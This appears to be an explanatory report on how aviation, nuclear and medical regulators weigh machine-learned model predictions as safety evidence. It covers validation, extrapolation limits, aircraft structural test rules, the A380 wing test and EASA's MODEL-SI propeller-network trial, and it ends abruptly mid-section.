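# Machine-learned predictions as safety evidence: precedents from aviation, nuclear power and medicine

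## What regulators accept as evidence and where learned models come in

In most countries, a regulator must approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, a reactor before it starts up and a new drug before it is sold. The regulator decides on evidence that the maker or operator supplies. Much of this evidence comes from physical tests, but some has to come from calculation because certain tests are too expensive or impossible to run. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003), a survey of how engineers judge simulations, gives the example of the containment building around a nuclear reactor, since no one is going to break a full-size one to see how it fails.

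Most such calculations use a physics-based model, which is built from physical equations, usually with some constants fitted to experiments. A learned model instead uses machine learning to infer the relation between inputs and outputs from data. Developers have begun to offer predictions from learned models as safety evidence, and regulators have had to decide how much weight to give them, mostly using rules written for older kinds of evidence.

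### Safety cases and what goes into them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators came to rely on safety cases after several disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Safety cases* (June 2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide that Britain's nuclear inspectors now use, describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim might be that a reactor's fuel keeps its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The evidence might be a calculation, a test result or a record of how similar fuel has behaved, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The definition in *Safety Case*, from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), limits a safety case to "a given application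 in a given operating environment", so a good case for one use does not show that the system is safe for another.

An organisation can have a safety case without having thought about safety. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with 14 service personnel aboard, and the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave later criticised its safety case in detail. ONR reprints the list of failings for its inspectors. Some outside consultants wrote such cases without ever having examined the type of aircraft. The writers argued that the aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the regulator's new guide is meant to make safety cases documents that operators use again.

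Aviation regulators ask for similar material under the name "means of compliance". A draft circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Means of Compliance Considerations*, sorts it into design review, testing, analysis and inspection. The FAA's record *Means of Compliance* (2024) lists the circular as inactive, so it indicates the agency's thinking but has no force. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Appendix A to AMC 21.A.15(b) Means of compliance codes* divides the material more finely, with separate codes for calculation, laboratory tests, ground tests, flight tests and simulation.

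A test is the most direct evidence, though only for the conditions tested, and some airworthiness rules require a test or an inspection. Analysis can be anything from a textbook formula to a large computer simulation. A manufacturer can also argue from similarity, claiming that a new design is so close to an approved one that the old evidence still holds. The FAA warns that manufacturers have relied too heavily on approved data after changing something that mattered, such as the routing of flight controls or the calibration of a throttle lock, and that the result can be catastrophic. Manufacturers can also use service experience, the record of how a product has behaved in use, but a new design has none.

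In the draft circular, the FAA writes that it "approves the data, not the analytical technique". It keeps no list of approved computer codes, and a well-established technique does not guarantee a valid result. Under this approach, an applicant may use a neural network to produce evidence, but no network is approved in advance, and an applicant who succeeds with one must still argue the next use from the start. When a regulator accepts a result as proof that a requirement is met, engineers say the applicant has received certification credit for it.

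### How engineers check a calculation

Suppose a steel beam rests on a support at each end and carries a load in the middle. For a beam with a rectangular cross-section, the sag at the middle is

sag = F L³ / (4 E b h³)

where F is the load, L the span, b the width, h the depth and E a measured number for the stiffness of steel. Double the span and the beam sags eight times as far.

Verification means checking that a computer solves this equation correctly. That takes a minute for one line of algebra, but it is a discipline of its own for a simulation that divides a reactor vessel into millions of cells. Validation means comparing the model's predictions with measurements of the real thing, in this case loaded beams. Oberkampf and colleagues quote the engineer Patrick Roache's summary, "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics." They put verification first because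 two errors can cancel, letting a faulty program match a measurement by luck. A blind test, in which the modeller has not seen the measurements beforehand, guards against people adjusting a model until it fits.

Specialists disagree about whether validation includes judging whether a model is good enough. The US Department of Defense has tended to include that judgement. Oberkampf and colleagues use validation to mean only measuring how far prediction and experiment differ, and leave someone else to decide whether the difference is acceptable. Their narrower definition suits regulation better, since the modeller can measure the difference while the regulator keeps the decision.

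A model's validation domain is the range of conditions covered by the measurements that support it, and using the model outside that range is extrapolation. Oberkampf and colleagues say that most engineering design falls wholly inside the validation domain, while crash predictions for new car structures fall partly outside it. For many of the systems whose failure would do the most harm, they see no overlap between the conditions of use and the validation domain, because nobody can run experiments under closely related conditions. Predictions for these systems rest on inference from the tested cases, and they doubt that a model whose constants engineers have tuned to match existing tests gives even a starting point for that inference.

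The main source of uncertainty also changes outside the domain. Ten beams from the same mill will sag by slightly different amounts, and no amount of study will remove that variation. This uncertainty comes from chance and is called aleatory. If nobody has ever loaded such a beam in a fire, the uncertainty comes from ignorance. It is called epistemic, and an experiment would reduce it. Ignorance dominates far from the tested conditions, as Oberkampf and colleagues point out for reactors in accident conditions. The scatter in the existing data then gives little idea of how wrong a prediction could be. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to estimate how far a prediction may lie from the true value, and how likely that is. A regulator compares that estimate with the margin, the distance between the predicted value and the limit at which harm begins. If a ceiling cracks at 20 mm of sag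 and the model predicts 12 mm, the margin is 8 mm, which is ample if the prediction is accurate to within 1 mm but not if it may be off by 10 mm.

The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, asks operators to validate a calculation method for each application, preferably against experience or experiment. If an operator chains several models together, each one needs validation for its own role. Operators should also test how sensitive their conclusions are to their assumptions. On the limits of the data, the draft says that "extrapolation beyond these limits should not be used unless justified." Consultation on the draft closed on 18 September, and the final version is due in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

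### Machine learning in the product, in the evidence and in the paperwork

People who discuss AI in safety regulation often conflate uses that have little in common. For example, a manufacturer could put a neural network inside an airliner's brake controller to set the brake pressure at every landing. It could use a network during development to predict stopping distances on a wet runway, and give the regulator those predictions in place of some runway tests. Or it could have a language model draft the compliance report or check one that an engineer wrote.

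The network in the controller is part of the product, so its own safety has to be assessed. ONR (2026) sets out a route map for regulating such systems in nuclear plants. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, also treat the AI as the thing that needs a safety case. They argue that traditional cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which generative AI lacks.

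The stopping-distance model is not installed on the aircraft, but if its predictions are 10% too optimistic, the regulator approves brakes that are weaker than predicted, and every aircraft of that type has them. The report-writing model produces no measurements or predictions, and its mistakes are gaps in an argument or statements that the evidence does not support. The cases that follow concern these last two uses, learned models that predict how a product behaves and AI systems that write or check safety documents. They cover learned software inside products only where regulators have borrowed the rules for evidence about it.

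ONR deals with both in a single passage, new in the June 2026 guide. A safety case should be open about where and how its authors used AI, whether for drafting text, compiling arguments or safety analysis, and the operator has to oversee the results. ONR's draft principles call for disclosure only where AI has had a "substantial influence" on content or analysis, which leaves the operator to judge what counts as substantial. Neither text covers how checks on analysis and drafting should differ. They have to differ because an engineer can compare a predicted stopping distance with a runway test, whereas a drafted argument needs a competent reader to follow it step by step. Aviation has a formal procedure, tool qualification, for deciding when engineers may rely on a software tool's output without that kind of check. The Nimrod review is a reason to take the matter seriously, since consultants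 in that case produced large amounts of unread paperwork even without AI.

### The beam, the formula and the network

Suppose a company in the beam example has no formula but has records of several hundred beam tests. Every beam was 5 cm wide, spanned 2 to 4 metres and carried 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a tonne. The beams came from real buildings, where designers make longer beams deeper, and their depth was always one-twentieth of the span. The company trains a network to predict sag from span and depth.

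With those proportions the span drops out of the formula. L/h is always 20, and for ordinary steel (E about 200 gigapascals) every beam in the records sags by 2 mm. A network that predicts 2 mm every time therefore does extremely well, even if the company holds back a fifth of the tests and scores the network on them.

Now an engineer asks about a beam 4 metres long and 10 cm deep. Both figures occur in the records, but never together. The formula gives 16 mm, but the network may well give 2 mm, and the data don't determine what it will predict.

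A reviewer would have trouble catching this, because the network has no stated mechanism that would show span is missing. The formula is derived from assumptions that anyone can look up, including that the steel springs back when the load comes off. For the thin beam, that assumption fails at a load of about 21 kilonewtons if the steel is an ordinary structural grade, and beyond that point the formula is wrong too. But an engineer can calculate that limit from the theory before loading anything. For the network, an engineer can find where the predictions fail only by testing. Checking each input against its range would not have helped, since the new beam passes that check.

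The underlying fault is that nobody chose those beams to separate the effect of span from the effect of depth. Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* makes the same point in general terms. Physics-based models use data to set a few constants and check the result, but a learned model depends on data for everything, so its credibility has to start with the data. The first question on the laboratory's list is whether the data represent the intended population.

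Held-back test data do not answer that question. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, say that the usual practice of scoring a trained model on separate test data is insufficient, even as verification. They distinguish verification from validation, which assesses whether a model is acceptable for a particular purpose. They also list errors that come from training. Training on a different sample of beams would have produced a different network, and training on the same beams from a different random starting point often would have too.

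Many learned models in engineering are surrogates, which are fast models trained to reproduce a slower simulation or an experiment. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts how fast a Greenland glacier flows. Its training data came from a simulation that used simplified equations for the ice. Such a network can match the simulation perfectly and still be wrong about the glacier, so a claim that a surrogate is "99% accurate" means little unless its developers state what they compared it with.

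Physics-based models also rely on data. The E in the beam formula is a measurement, and engineers have long used correlations, which are curves fitted to test results, where the physics was too hard to solve. Oberkampf and colleagues describe how specialists in structural vibration tune their models to tests because the way joints deform is poorly understood, and how modellers of flows that mix liquid and gas do something similar. Regulators therefore had experience with fitted evidence before they were offered neural networks. Neural networks differ mostly in how much of the model is fitted and how easily a person can inspect it. A reviewer can plot a curve with two constants and see where it departs from the data, but can't do this for a network with many thousands of constants. The equations around a fitted part also help. Jakeman and colleagues report progress in estimating extrapolation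 error for hybrids, in which reliable physics equations surround a less reliable fitted component, but they say that reliable methods for purely learned models still need significant research.

### What to ask of each case

The precedents come from industries with different laws and vocabularies, but the same questions apply to all of them.

1. What did the prediction replace? A model that replaces a full-scale test carries more weight than one that helps engineers choose which tests to run. The term for this is context of use: the exact question a model answers and the part it plays in the decision.
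2. What did anyone check the model against? Measurements of the real product count for more than another simulation, and a blind test counts for more than data the modeller had already seen.
3. How far did the regulator trust it beyond its data? As the beam shows, this includes untested combinations of familiar conditions.
4. Who did the checking? It may have been the developer, an independent reviewer or the regulator's own staff, and they may or may not have had access to the data and the model.
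5. What happens if the prediction is wrong? A wide margin or a later test can catch an error before it hurts anyone. Model risk combines how much the decision rests on the model with the harm a wrong decision would do, and medical regulators have made a graded scheme out of it.

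## Analysis and simulation in place of aircraft tests

Since the early 1940s, American aviation rules have restricted when a manufacturer can calculate the strength of an aircraft instead of testing it. Under the current rule for large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.307, a manufacturer may rely on structural analysis only for the kind of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". The manufacturer must test any other structure at loads high enough to confirm that it behaves as required. The European rule, CS 25.307, is the same. The FAA matched its wording to Europe's in *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, mainly to clarify how high the test loads must be.

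*CS 25.301 Loads*, a compilation of rules and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives two levels of required strength. The structure must carry the limit load, the largest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry the ultimate load, usually 1.5 times the limit load, for at least three seconds without failing.

### When old tests still count

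In *Proof of Structure* (2014), the FAA accepts that showing compliance by tests alone is usually impractical and that much of the evidence will come from analysis. The amount of new testing it expects depends on how closely a structure resembles one the manufacturer has already tested.

A structure counts as new if its materials, geometry or load paths (the routes forces take through the airframe) differ significantly from those of tested designs. A new structure normally needs tests to limit and ultimate load, on large parts or on a nearly complete airframe. A manufacturer that switches from aluminium to carbon fibre would normally need these tests, however well its computer model had worked for aluminium.

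If a design is comparable to a tested one but has, for example, different spacing between the wing ribs, limited extra tests may be enough. A derivative, which is nearly identical to a tested design, may need no new tests. The FAA's example is a heavier version of an aircraft, with thicker parts and larger fasteners to carry the extra load but the same materials and layout. Manufacturers have an incentive to call a design a derivative, and the FAA asks them to justify any claim that a structure is not new.

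Both agencies trust standard formulas for simple structures, particularly if the assumptions are conservative. They are stricter about finite element models, which divide a structure into small pieces and solve the equations for all of them together. They consider these models reliable for the complex structures of modern aircraft only when full-scale tests have validated them.

A test can overstate a design's strength, because the one wing tested might happen to contain unusually strong metal. A manufacturer that relies on tests alone for a structure with no backup path for the load must therefore raise the test loads, typically by 15% for metals.

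A strength calculation also depends on knowing the loads the aircraft will meet in flight. EASA generally expects the manufacturer of a new type to check its load predictions against in-flight measurements. A manufacturer with a good record on a similar aircraft may be able to rely instead on fluid-dynamics simulations validated in a wind tunnel, but adding winglets or greatly changing the aircraft's size can count as a significant difference from the earlier one. The test flights generally don't need to exceed about 80% of limit load, and engineers extrapolate to higher loads.

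If the predictions are too low, EASA wants engineers to find the faulty part of the analysis rather than multiply everything by a correction factor. For example, if the error varies with Mach number, they should examine how the model corrects for Mach number. This advice assumes that the model has a separate part for each physical effect, which a neural network trained on load data would not normally have.

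### EASA's draft memorandum on simulation

In July 2020 EASA proposed a memorandum, CM-S-014, on simulation as evidence for the structure of large aeroplanes. The proposal, *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), was open for comment for three weeks. EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) listed the final version as still in preparation in November 2024. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, dated 17 December 2025, lists it at "CRD review", the stage at which the agency works through the comments. There was still no final date or final text more than five years after the proposal.

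Such memoranda are not binding even when final. EASA drafted this one because manufacturers were simulating more and testing less, which the industry calls certification by analysis. The agency finds the term slightly confusing because it implies that testing has become unnecessary.

The draft begins with verification, which has two parts. Code verification checks the program. Engineers run it on a problem with a known answer, repeat the run with a finer mesh (the grid of small pieces that stands for the structure) and confirm that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. The software developer usually does this, and has to repeat it only when the program changes. Calculation verification covers a single analysis, including its inputs, mesh and numerical errors, and engineers must do it for each new analysis. Like the FAA, EASA does not approve software in advance.

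EASA describes a pyramid of tests for validation. The pyramid starts with many small samples of material, moves up to joints and panels, and ends with a few large components or sometimes a whole aircraft. Engineers compare predictions with measurements at every level, which helps them trace a mismatch to its source. They should finish their predictions before they see the results, so that each comparison is a blind test.

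As a rule of thumb, predicted deformations should fall within 5% of the measurements, and predicted strains (how much the material stretches) within 10%. EASA treats both figures as typical values, citing an FAA paper for the first and a 2017 presentation by P. Safarian of the FAA for the second. Larger errors may be acceptable in non-critical areas.

When a model's prediction doesn't match the test results, engineers often calibrate the model by adjusting its constants until it agrees better with them. EASA accepts this if new experiments have improved the engineers' understanding of the physics. It warns against adjusting constants blindly, because they can end up with unrealistic values and the model may then fit only one set of tests. A reviewer can check a calibrated value for a metal's stiffness against its known range, but a neural network's weights have no physical values to compare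 them with, and training consists entirely of adjusting them to fit data.

Both predictions and measurements should come with error bands. If the bands overlap completely, engineers usually consider the match satisfactory, "although both could still be wrong", as EASA puts it. Engineers could also describe each uncertain input as a probability distribution and run the simulation many times to see how the results spread, but at the time of the draft this was mostly confined to research. Manufacturers normally rely on conservative assumptions and on safety factors such as the 1.5 for ultimate load, which come from experience rather than from probability calculations. EASA expects a manufacturer that wants to reduce those allowances, or to run fewer tests, to analyse uncertainty more thoroughly.

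On extrapolation, EASA distinguishes cases by how much the intended use overlaps with the validation domain:

- **Inside it.** The manufacturer tests the most severe load cases and uses the validated model for milder ones.
- **Partly outside it.** An approved aircraft gets heavier and the loads rise. The model may still be usable, perhaps with limited extra tests.
- **Wholly outside it.** A model of birds hitting metal structures has to predict what happens to a composite one. The manufacturer cannot use it without more validation, typically new tests.

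EASA suggests that a manufacturer could also set a threshold, such as 80% of the maximum allowable strain, and run more tests if the calculated strain exceeds it. The combined effect of several small changes may need new validation even if no single change did. The agency concedes that these decisions depend on engineering judgement and can lead to long discussions with applicants.

EASA describes modern simulation tools as "deceivingly simple to use" and expects manufacturers to show that their analysts have the training and experience to interpret the results. Manufacturers also have to be able to retrieve or reproduce an analysis for as long as the design is in service, which may mean keeping old computers as well as old files.

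### The A380 wing that broke early

On 14 February 2006, the wing of an A380 test airframe broke in Toulouse while Airbus engineers were bending it to show that it could carry its ultimate load, 1.5 times limit load. It had already passed limit load, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006) reports that the wing had reached 1.45 times limit load when it broke, with the tip bent upward by 24.3 feet (7.4 metres). ATW's *Other News* (2006) places the break between the engines, as the load was rising from 1.45 towards 1.5. The wing therefore fell about 3.3% short of the required load.

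A difference of 3.3% would usually count as a good result for a model, but an error that small can decide whether a wing passes, because spare strength adds weight and designers leave as little of it as they can. The difference is smaller than those in EASA's later rule of thumb, although these apply to deformation and strain, not to the load at which a wing breaks. The test also located the weak point, so the engineers had something specific to correct in both the wing and the model.

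Airbus intended to show that the A380's wing was compliant through structural analysis and production improvements, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus has to prove A380 wing is compliant after early 'rupture'*. In Flight International, Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, ruled out repeating the test on a second wing and said "we have enough elements to prove that the wing is good". The aviation journalist Max Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus was fitting a small strengthening package to aircraft on the production line while its engineers analysed the rupture and worked on a long-term fix to present to EASA.

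Under EASA's guidance, a manufacturer whose test specimen fails below ultimate load has to investigate the specimen, the loads and the analysis. Whether it must test again depends on how well it understands the failure and on whether the test can validate the analysis. EASA and the FAA both certified the A380 in December 2006.

Airbus planned to prove by calculation that the strengthened wing could carry its ultimate load. However, the engineers could correct that calculation against a test in which a real wing had carried 97% of the required load, so they had to extrapolate only slightly. If Airbus had offered the original analysis without a test, nobody would have known about the weak point between the engines.

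### Seats, evacuations and helicopters

Aircraft seats must protect their occupants in a survivable crash. Manufacturers show that they do by strapping a dummy into a seat on a sled and abruptly changing the sled's speed. The rule, 14 CFR 25.562, also permits "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat", as quoted in the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012).

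When the FAA proposed the equivalent rule for small aeroplanes in 1986, it said there was not enough data to let analysis replace the tests, but chose wording that would allow this later. A consortium of companies, universities, research institutes and government agencies then developed a method, and the FAA issued its first guidance in 2003. It updated the guidance in *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), known as AC 20-146A. The FAA's online record, *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2024), dates the current issue to 29 November 2024.

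Under this guidance, a manufacturer can use simulation to find the seat or layout most likely to fail, and then test that one. It can also use simulation to show that a modified seat passes, but only after a baseline seat, which represents a family of similar seats, has passed the dynamic tests. Other seats in the family might have different leg spacing or rivet positions. A major change, such as a significantly different way of passing the load through a joint, requires another sled test unless the FAA grants an exception.

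The model also has to match the tests closely. EASA cites the FAA's criterion that the predicted peak head injury score should be within 100 units of the measured one, which is a tenth of the legal limit of 1,000. The simulated score also has to stay below a reduced limit, which the FAA guidance uses to allow for scatter between tests. The FAA uses "occupant" to mean the dummy, not a person, so even a model that reproduces the test perfectly doesn't show how well the dummy represents a human body.

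Evacuation is harder to calculate. For an aeroplane with more than 44 passenger seats, 14 CFR 25.803 requires the manufacturer to show that everyone aboard can get out within 90 seconds under simulated emergency conditions. The default is a full demonstration with volunteers, but since 1978 the FAA has been able to accept a combination of analysis and testing instead, if it finds that the combination provides equivalent data. Some testing is therefore always required, though it need not be a full evacuation.

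There are no equations for how hundreds of passengers behave at an exit, so an evacuation analysis has to rely on measurements, such as how quickly people left through similar doors in earlier demonstrations. In that respect, it resembles a learned model more than a stress calculation does. It also has the same weakness as the network in the beam example, because the data may not cover a new combination of cabin layout and exits.

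For helicopters, the *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) set out how a manufacturer could use flight simulation to show compliance with the European rules on flight characteristics. The guidelines come from the research project RoCS (Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation). The process starts from the individual paragraphs of the rules, and each proposed use of a simulation is judged on influence, predictability and credibility. Influence is how much the certification decision relies on the simulation. Predictability concerns how far the simulation has to go beyond the conditions in which it has been checked against flight tests. Credibility is how much confidence the supporting evidence justifies.

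A simulation that helps pilots choose which manoeuvres to fly has little influence, so a wrong answer may only waste a flight. The same simulation needs much stronger evidence if it replaces the flight. Even a credible model may have to make predictions far outside the tested conditions. Under US guidance on computer models of medical devices, the amount of evidence a model needs also depends on its influence. The RoCS guidelines are preliminary and have no legal force, so flight tests are still normally required unless the regulator agrees to a substitute.

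### How much further simulation should go

Industry and government researchers want analysis to replace more tests, and NASA sponsored a guide to certification by analysis in 2021. One reason is cost and another is safety. EASA accepts the safety argument, which is that a simulation can cover many more conditions than a test programme and may find a dangerous one that nobody would have tested. Some conditions cannot be produced for a test. For example, a pilot cannot choose the strength of a gust, so EASA does not require flight tests of gust loads.

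The main objection is that nobody knows how large a model's error is in conditions where it has not been measured. Oberkampf and colleagues made this point about systems used entirely outside the validation domain. The customary safety factors provide limited assurance there, because they come from experience with structures that engineers already understood.

This objection is much stronger for the first design of its kind than for the tenth variant of a tested one. The rules on wings and seats already reflect this, since they require a physical test of the first design but let analysis replace repeat tests. Advocates of simulation have a good case for counting more designs as variants, but a weaker one for skipping the first test. Airbus had long experience of building wings, and the A380's wing still failed below the required load when it was tested.

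Recent standards give simulation a larger role, mostly outside structural design. SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification* (2025) covers aircraft, products and systems but excludes structural design. In September 2026, the European standards body EUROCAE published *ED-342 Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026), which allows piloted simulator flights to replace some or all of the handling flight tests for aircraft that take off and land vertically. This is a bold step because these aircraft have so little service history, although the simulator flights do involve a real pilot's reactions.

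The draft European aerospace standard prEN 9247 covers the verification and validation of numerical models. iTeh Standards' *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations* (2026) lists it as not yet published. Its drafters want to prepare for a larger role for simulation in certification without replacing processes that already work. In British military aviation, the UK government's *Regulatory Article 5812* governs claims for certification credit from simulation. If no suitable standard exists for an application, its guidance allows a combination of other standards, established processes and past assurance evidence.

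As of February 2026, the American rule on structures still limits analysis to the kinds of structure on which it has proved reliable, according to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.307*.

None of this wording bars a learned model, but EASA wrote its memorandum for methods that solve physical equations on a mesh. The agency notes that many of the same considerations apply to other kinds of analysis. Blind predictions, error bands and limits on extrapolation can be applied to a neural network without much difficulty, but code verification cannot, because a network trained only on data has no underlying equation whose exact solution can be compared with its output. A manufacturer that offered such a network as evidence would need a substitute for code verification. EASA has been drafting separate rules for machine learning.

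## A learned aerodynamic model tried as certification evidence

EASA has also managed a trial of a learned model as possible certification evidence. In the research project MODEL-SI, which ended in 2024, engineers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) trained a neural network to supply propeller forces to a flight simulation. Because this was research, EASA made no certification decision on the result. *Flight Simulation Model of a Multi-Fidelity Digital Twin of an eVTOL Drone*, by Pedrioli, Vaiuso and colleagues, describes the aircraft and the model. Three of the paper's nine authors work for EASA.

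Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) solves the equations of airflow on a fine mesh, and EASA notes that a manufacturer can run and store only a limited number of detailed simulations during one certification project. The agency therefore wanted a simpler model that engineers could run many times in a short period.

The test aircraft was the Skiron-X, a drone from the Boeing company Aurora Flight Sciences that weighs 22 kg and has a 5-metre wingspan. Four propellers lift it like a helicopter, and a fifth pushes it forward fast enough for the wing to carry its weight. The wake from the two front propellers hits the wing and the rear propellers, so the rear propellers produce less thrust at the same rotational speed. A formula that treats each propeller separately leaves out this effect.

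### A network inside a conventional simulation

Most of the ZHAW simulation is conventional. Physical equations describe the drone's motion, wing, tail and structure, and the network supplies only the thrust and torque of the five propellers. It calculates these ten numbers from the airspeed, two angles that give the direction of the airflow, and the rotational speed of each propeller. Jakeman and colleagues consider this kind of hybrid easier to assess than a purely learned model.

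The team trained the network in two stages. The first used about 2,000 runs of a fast propeller model, which calculates the force on each section of a blade but leaves out the wakes. The second used about 60 simulations in DUST, an open-source program that represents the wakes as moving particles. According to Apicella, Coretti and colleagues (2024), in *Lesson Learned*, one such simulation of a whole aircraft takes about a day on a local machine.

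The engineers first trained the network on data from the faster simulations, then froze some of its layers and retrained the rest on the DUST data, a technique called transfer learning. The faster simulations provide the general pattern, such as how thrust rises with rotational speed, and the DUST data corrects it for the wakes.

Sixty DUST runs are few for eight inputs, since testing every combination of just a low and a high value for each would take 2⁸ = 256 runs. The team therefore concentrated the DUST runs on typical conditions such as hover, climb, descent and cruise. The runs of the faster model covered a far wider range, including speeds of up to 33 metres per second, although the drone's top speed is 26. In the outer parts of that range, the network relies almost entirely on data from the faster model. Apicella and colleagues warn that predictions can be unreliable where data from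 the slower model are sparse or uneven.

### How the error estimate works

An ordinary trained network has one fixed value for each of its weights and gives one answer for each input. The ZHAW team used a Bayesian network, in which each weight is a probability distribution. To make a prediction, the program draws a value for every weight and calculates the thrust, then repeats this many times with new draws. ZHAW's *Case Study Training Material* (2024) describes the software. If N draws give thrusts T₁ to T_N, the prediction is their mean and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

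mean = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N) / N

s = √[ Σ (Tᵢ − mean)² / (N − 1) ]

If three draws give 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 newtons, the mean is 20 and s is 0.1. Draws of 17, 20 and 23 have the same mean, but s is 3. The draws should agree closely where there is plenty of training data and spread out where there is little. In a simulated transition from hover to forward flight, Pedrioli and colleagues found that the spread was generally larger during the transition, and they advise users to treat those results with more care.

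That is useful to a reviewer, but s measures only how much the draws differ. If the training simulations all overstated thrust by 10%, the draws could be almost identical and still be 10% too high. The spread may also stay stable where errors are higher. The project team reports this in the slides from its final event, EASA's *MODEL-SI* (2024), and suspects that the model cannot assign more uncertainty to harder cases.

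### An average error of 3%

The team compared its network with co-Kriging, an established statistical method that also combines low- and high-fidelity data and estimates its own uncertainty. For the final results, the team used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. The conference paper by Pedrioli and colleagues reports different errors for the same four models.

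| Model | Average error, final event | Average error, conference paper | Stated confidence, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, cheap runs only | 4.88% | 8.5% | 94.2% |
| Network, DUST runs only | 10.8% | 6.4% | 92.1% |
| Network, both combined | 3.06% | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Co-Kriging | 3.9% | 5.9% | 88.2% |

The combined network did best in both sets of results, but it beat co-Kriging by less than one percentage point in one set and about four in the other. Co-Kriging also trained faster, taking 4 minutes compared with the network's 55.

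The confidence figures are harder to interpret. They are identical in the two sets although every error changed, which is odd if they are meant to indicate the size of the errors. The team calculated them with its own percentage function, so 97.3% is not the probability that a prediction is correct. A regulator would learn more from a count of how many new measurements fall inside the model's predicted ranges. If the model gives a 95% range for each prediction, about 95 in every 100 should.

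All these errors are differences between the model's predictions and simulation results. The test points came from the same simulated data as the training points, and the team used no flight data to train the network. Pedrioli and colleagues do not state whether the errors refer to the runs that needed less computation or to DUST. If they refer to DUST, each of the five tests had only about 12 points.

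An error of 3.06% therefore shows only that the network closely reproduces the DUST simulations it was trained on. The team also ran three detailed CFD simulations of the whole aircraft with its propellers turning. Their thrust figures were 10% to 22% higher than DUST's for the front propeller, and between 9% lower and 13% higher for the rear one. The CFD results differed from each other, so they don't establish which figure is right, but the differences between simulators are several times larger than the network's average error. DUST also does not account for flow separation, in which air stops following the surface of a wing, and Apicella and colleagues found that it captured the wing's aerodynamics correctly only at low angles of attack.

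The team flew the drone with strain gauges and accelerometers on board, but used the flights only for a qualitative comparison. In steady flight and turns, the simulation followed the same trends as the measurements. This gives little evidence about the network, which affects only the propellers, because the predicted elevator angle and wing bending were almost the same with or without it. The simulation also underestimated the drone's drag, and therefore the propeller speed needed to maintain a given airspeed. An error in the network's thrust would be difficult to separate from that error in the conventional part of the simulation.

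Pedrioli and colleagues say another comparison, of wing bending and acceleration in gusts, demonstrates the model's "validity and reliability". However, they had broadly tuned the strength of the simulated gusts to match those same measurements, so the comparison was not a blind test. Under EASA's draft memorandum on structural simulation, it would count as calibration.

### Too few detailed simulations

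The team originally planned to use detailed CFD as the reference for everything else. To save computing time, they first replaced each spinning propeller with a flat disk that pushes air through. This is acceptable only when the air meets the disk almost head-on, which it often does not on this type of aircraft. Simulations with rotating propellers had some success, but the largest needed about 180 million mesh cells. They took so much computing time that the team could not build the planned database in a 20-month project and relied on DUST instead.

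This is a general difficulty with surrogates. Engineers use them because detailed simulations take a lot of computing time, which also limits the data available for training and checking the surrogate. Pedrazzini, Pedrioli and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Guidance with AI*, conclude that validation must use high-fidelity data that the model has not seen in training, so engineers have to produce still more of it.

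At the final event the team said that reliability "needs to improve to implement in certification", and that errors in the model were difficult to find. It also described networks used for this kind of curve fitting as mature and reliable. Both can be true, because a reliable fitting method can still produce a poor model from poor data. The team suggested combining CFD with programs like DUST, because their errors have different causes and each could be used to find errors in the other.

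Using an algorithm to help choose flight tests is more modest and looks closer to being practical. The team had an algorithm sort simulated flights into groups to find combinations of conditions in which loads were unusually high. It picked out a particular drone mass, probably because of a resonance. A manufacturer could use results like this to decide which flight tests to run. The tests would reveal false alarms, but nothing would reveal a dangerous condition that the algorithm missed.

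Stakeholders asked the team about the more ambitious use at the first workshop, which about 70 people attended. *Report on the Stakeholder Workshops* (Righi and Pedrioli, 2024) lists their questions, including whether the model could predict beyond the tested flight conditions and whether a regulator would accept it with limited flight data. The project did not produce the measurements needed to answer either question.

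### A learned airfoil checked against a wind tunnel

*Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2024) describes a network trained on CFD simulations of a standard wing profile for which NASA has published wind-tunnel measurements. The network predicts the lift and drag coefficients from the angle of attack and the Reynolds number (a measure that combines speed, size and the properties of the air).

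Kirsch and colleagues compared the network with both the simulation and the wind tunnel. In repeated tests on held-back simulation results, its typical error in the lift coefficient was about 0.0006, while the coefficient itself reaches roughly 1 at the steepest angles in the study. Errors against the wind tunnel were far larger, though below 20% over most of the range. They closely followed the errors of the parent simulation, so most of them came from the simulation. At some angles the network was closer to the measurements than the simulation was, but only because its small deviations from the simulation happened to be toward the measurements.

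The study also accounts for uncertainty source by source, using a method from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers with one term added for the network:

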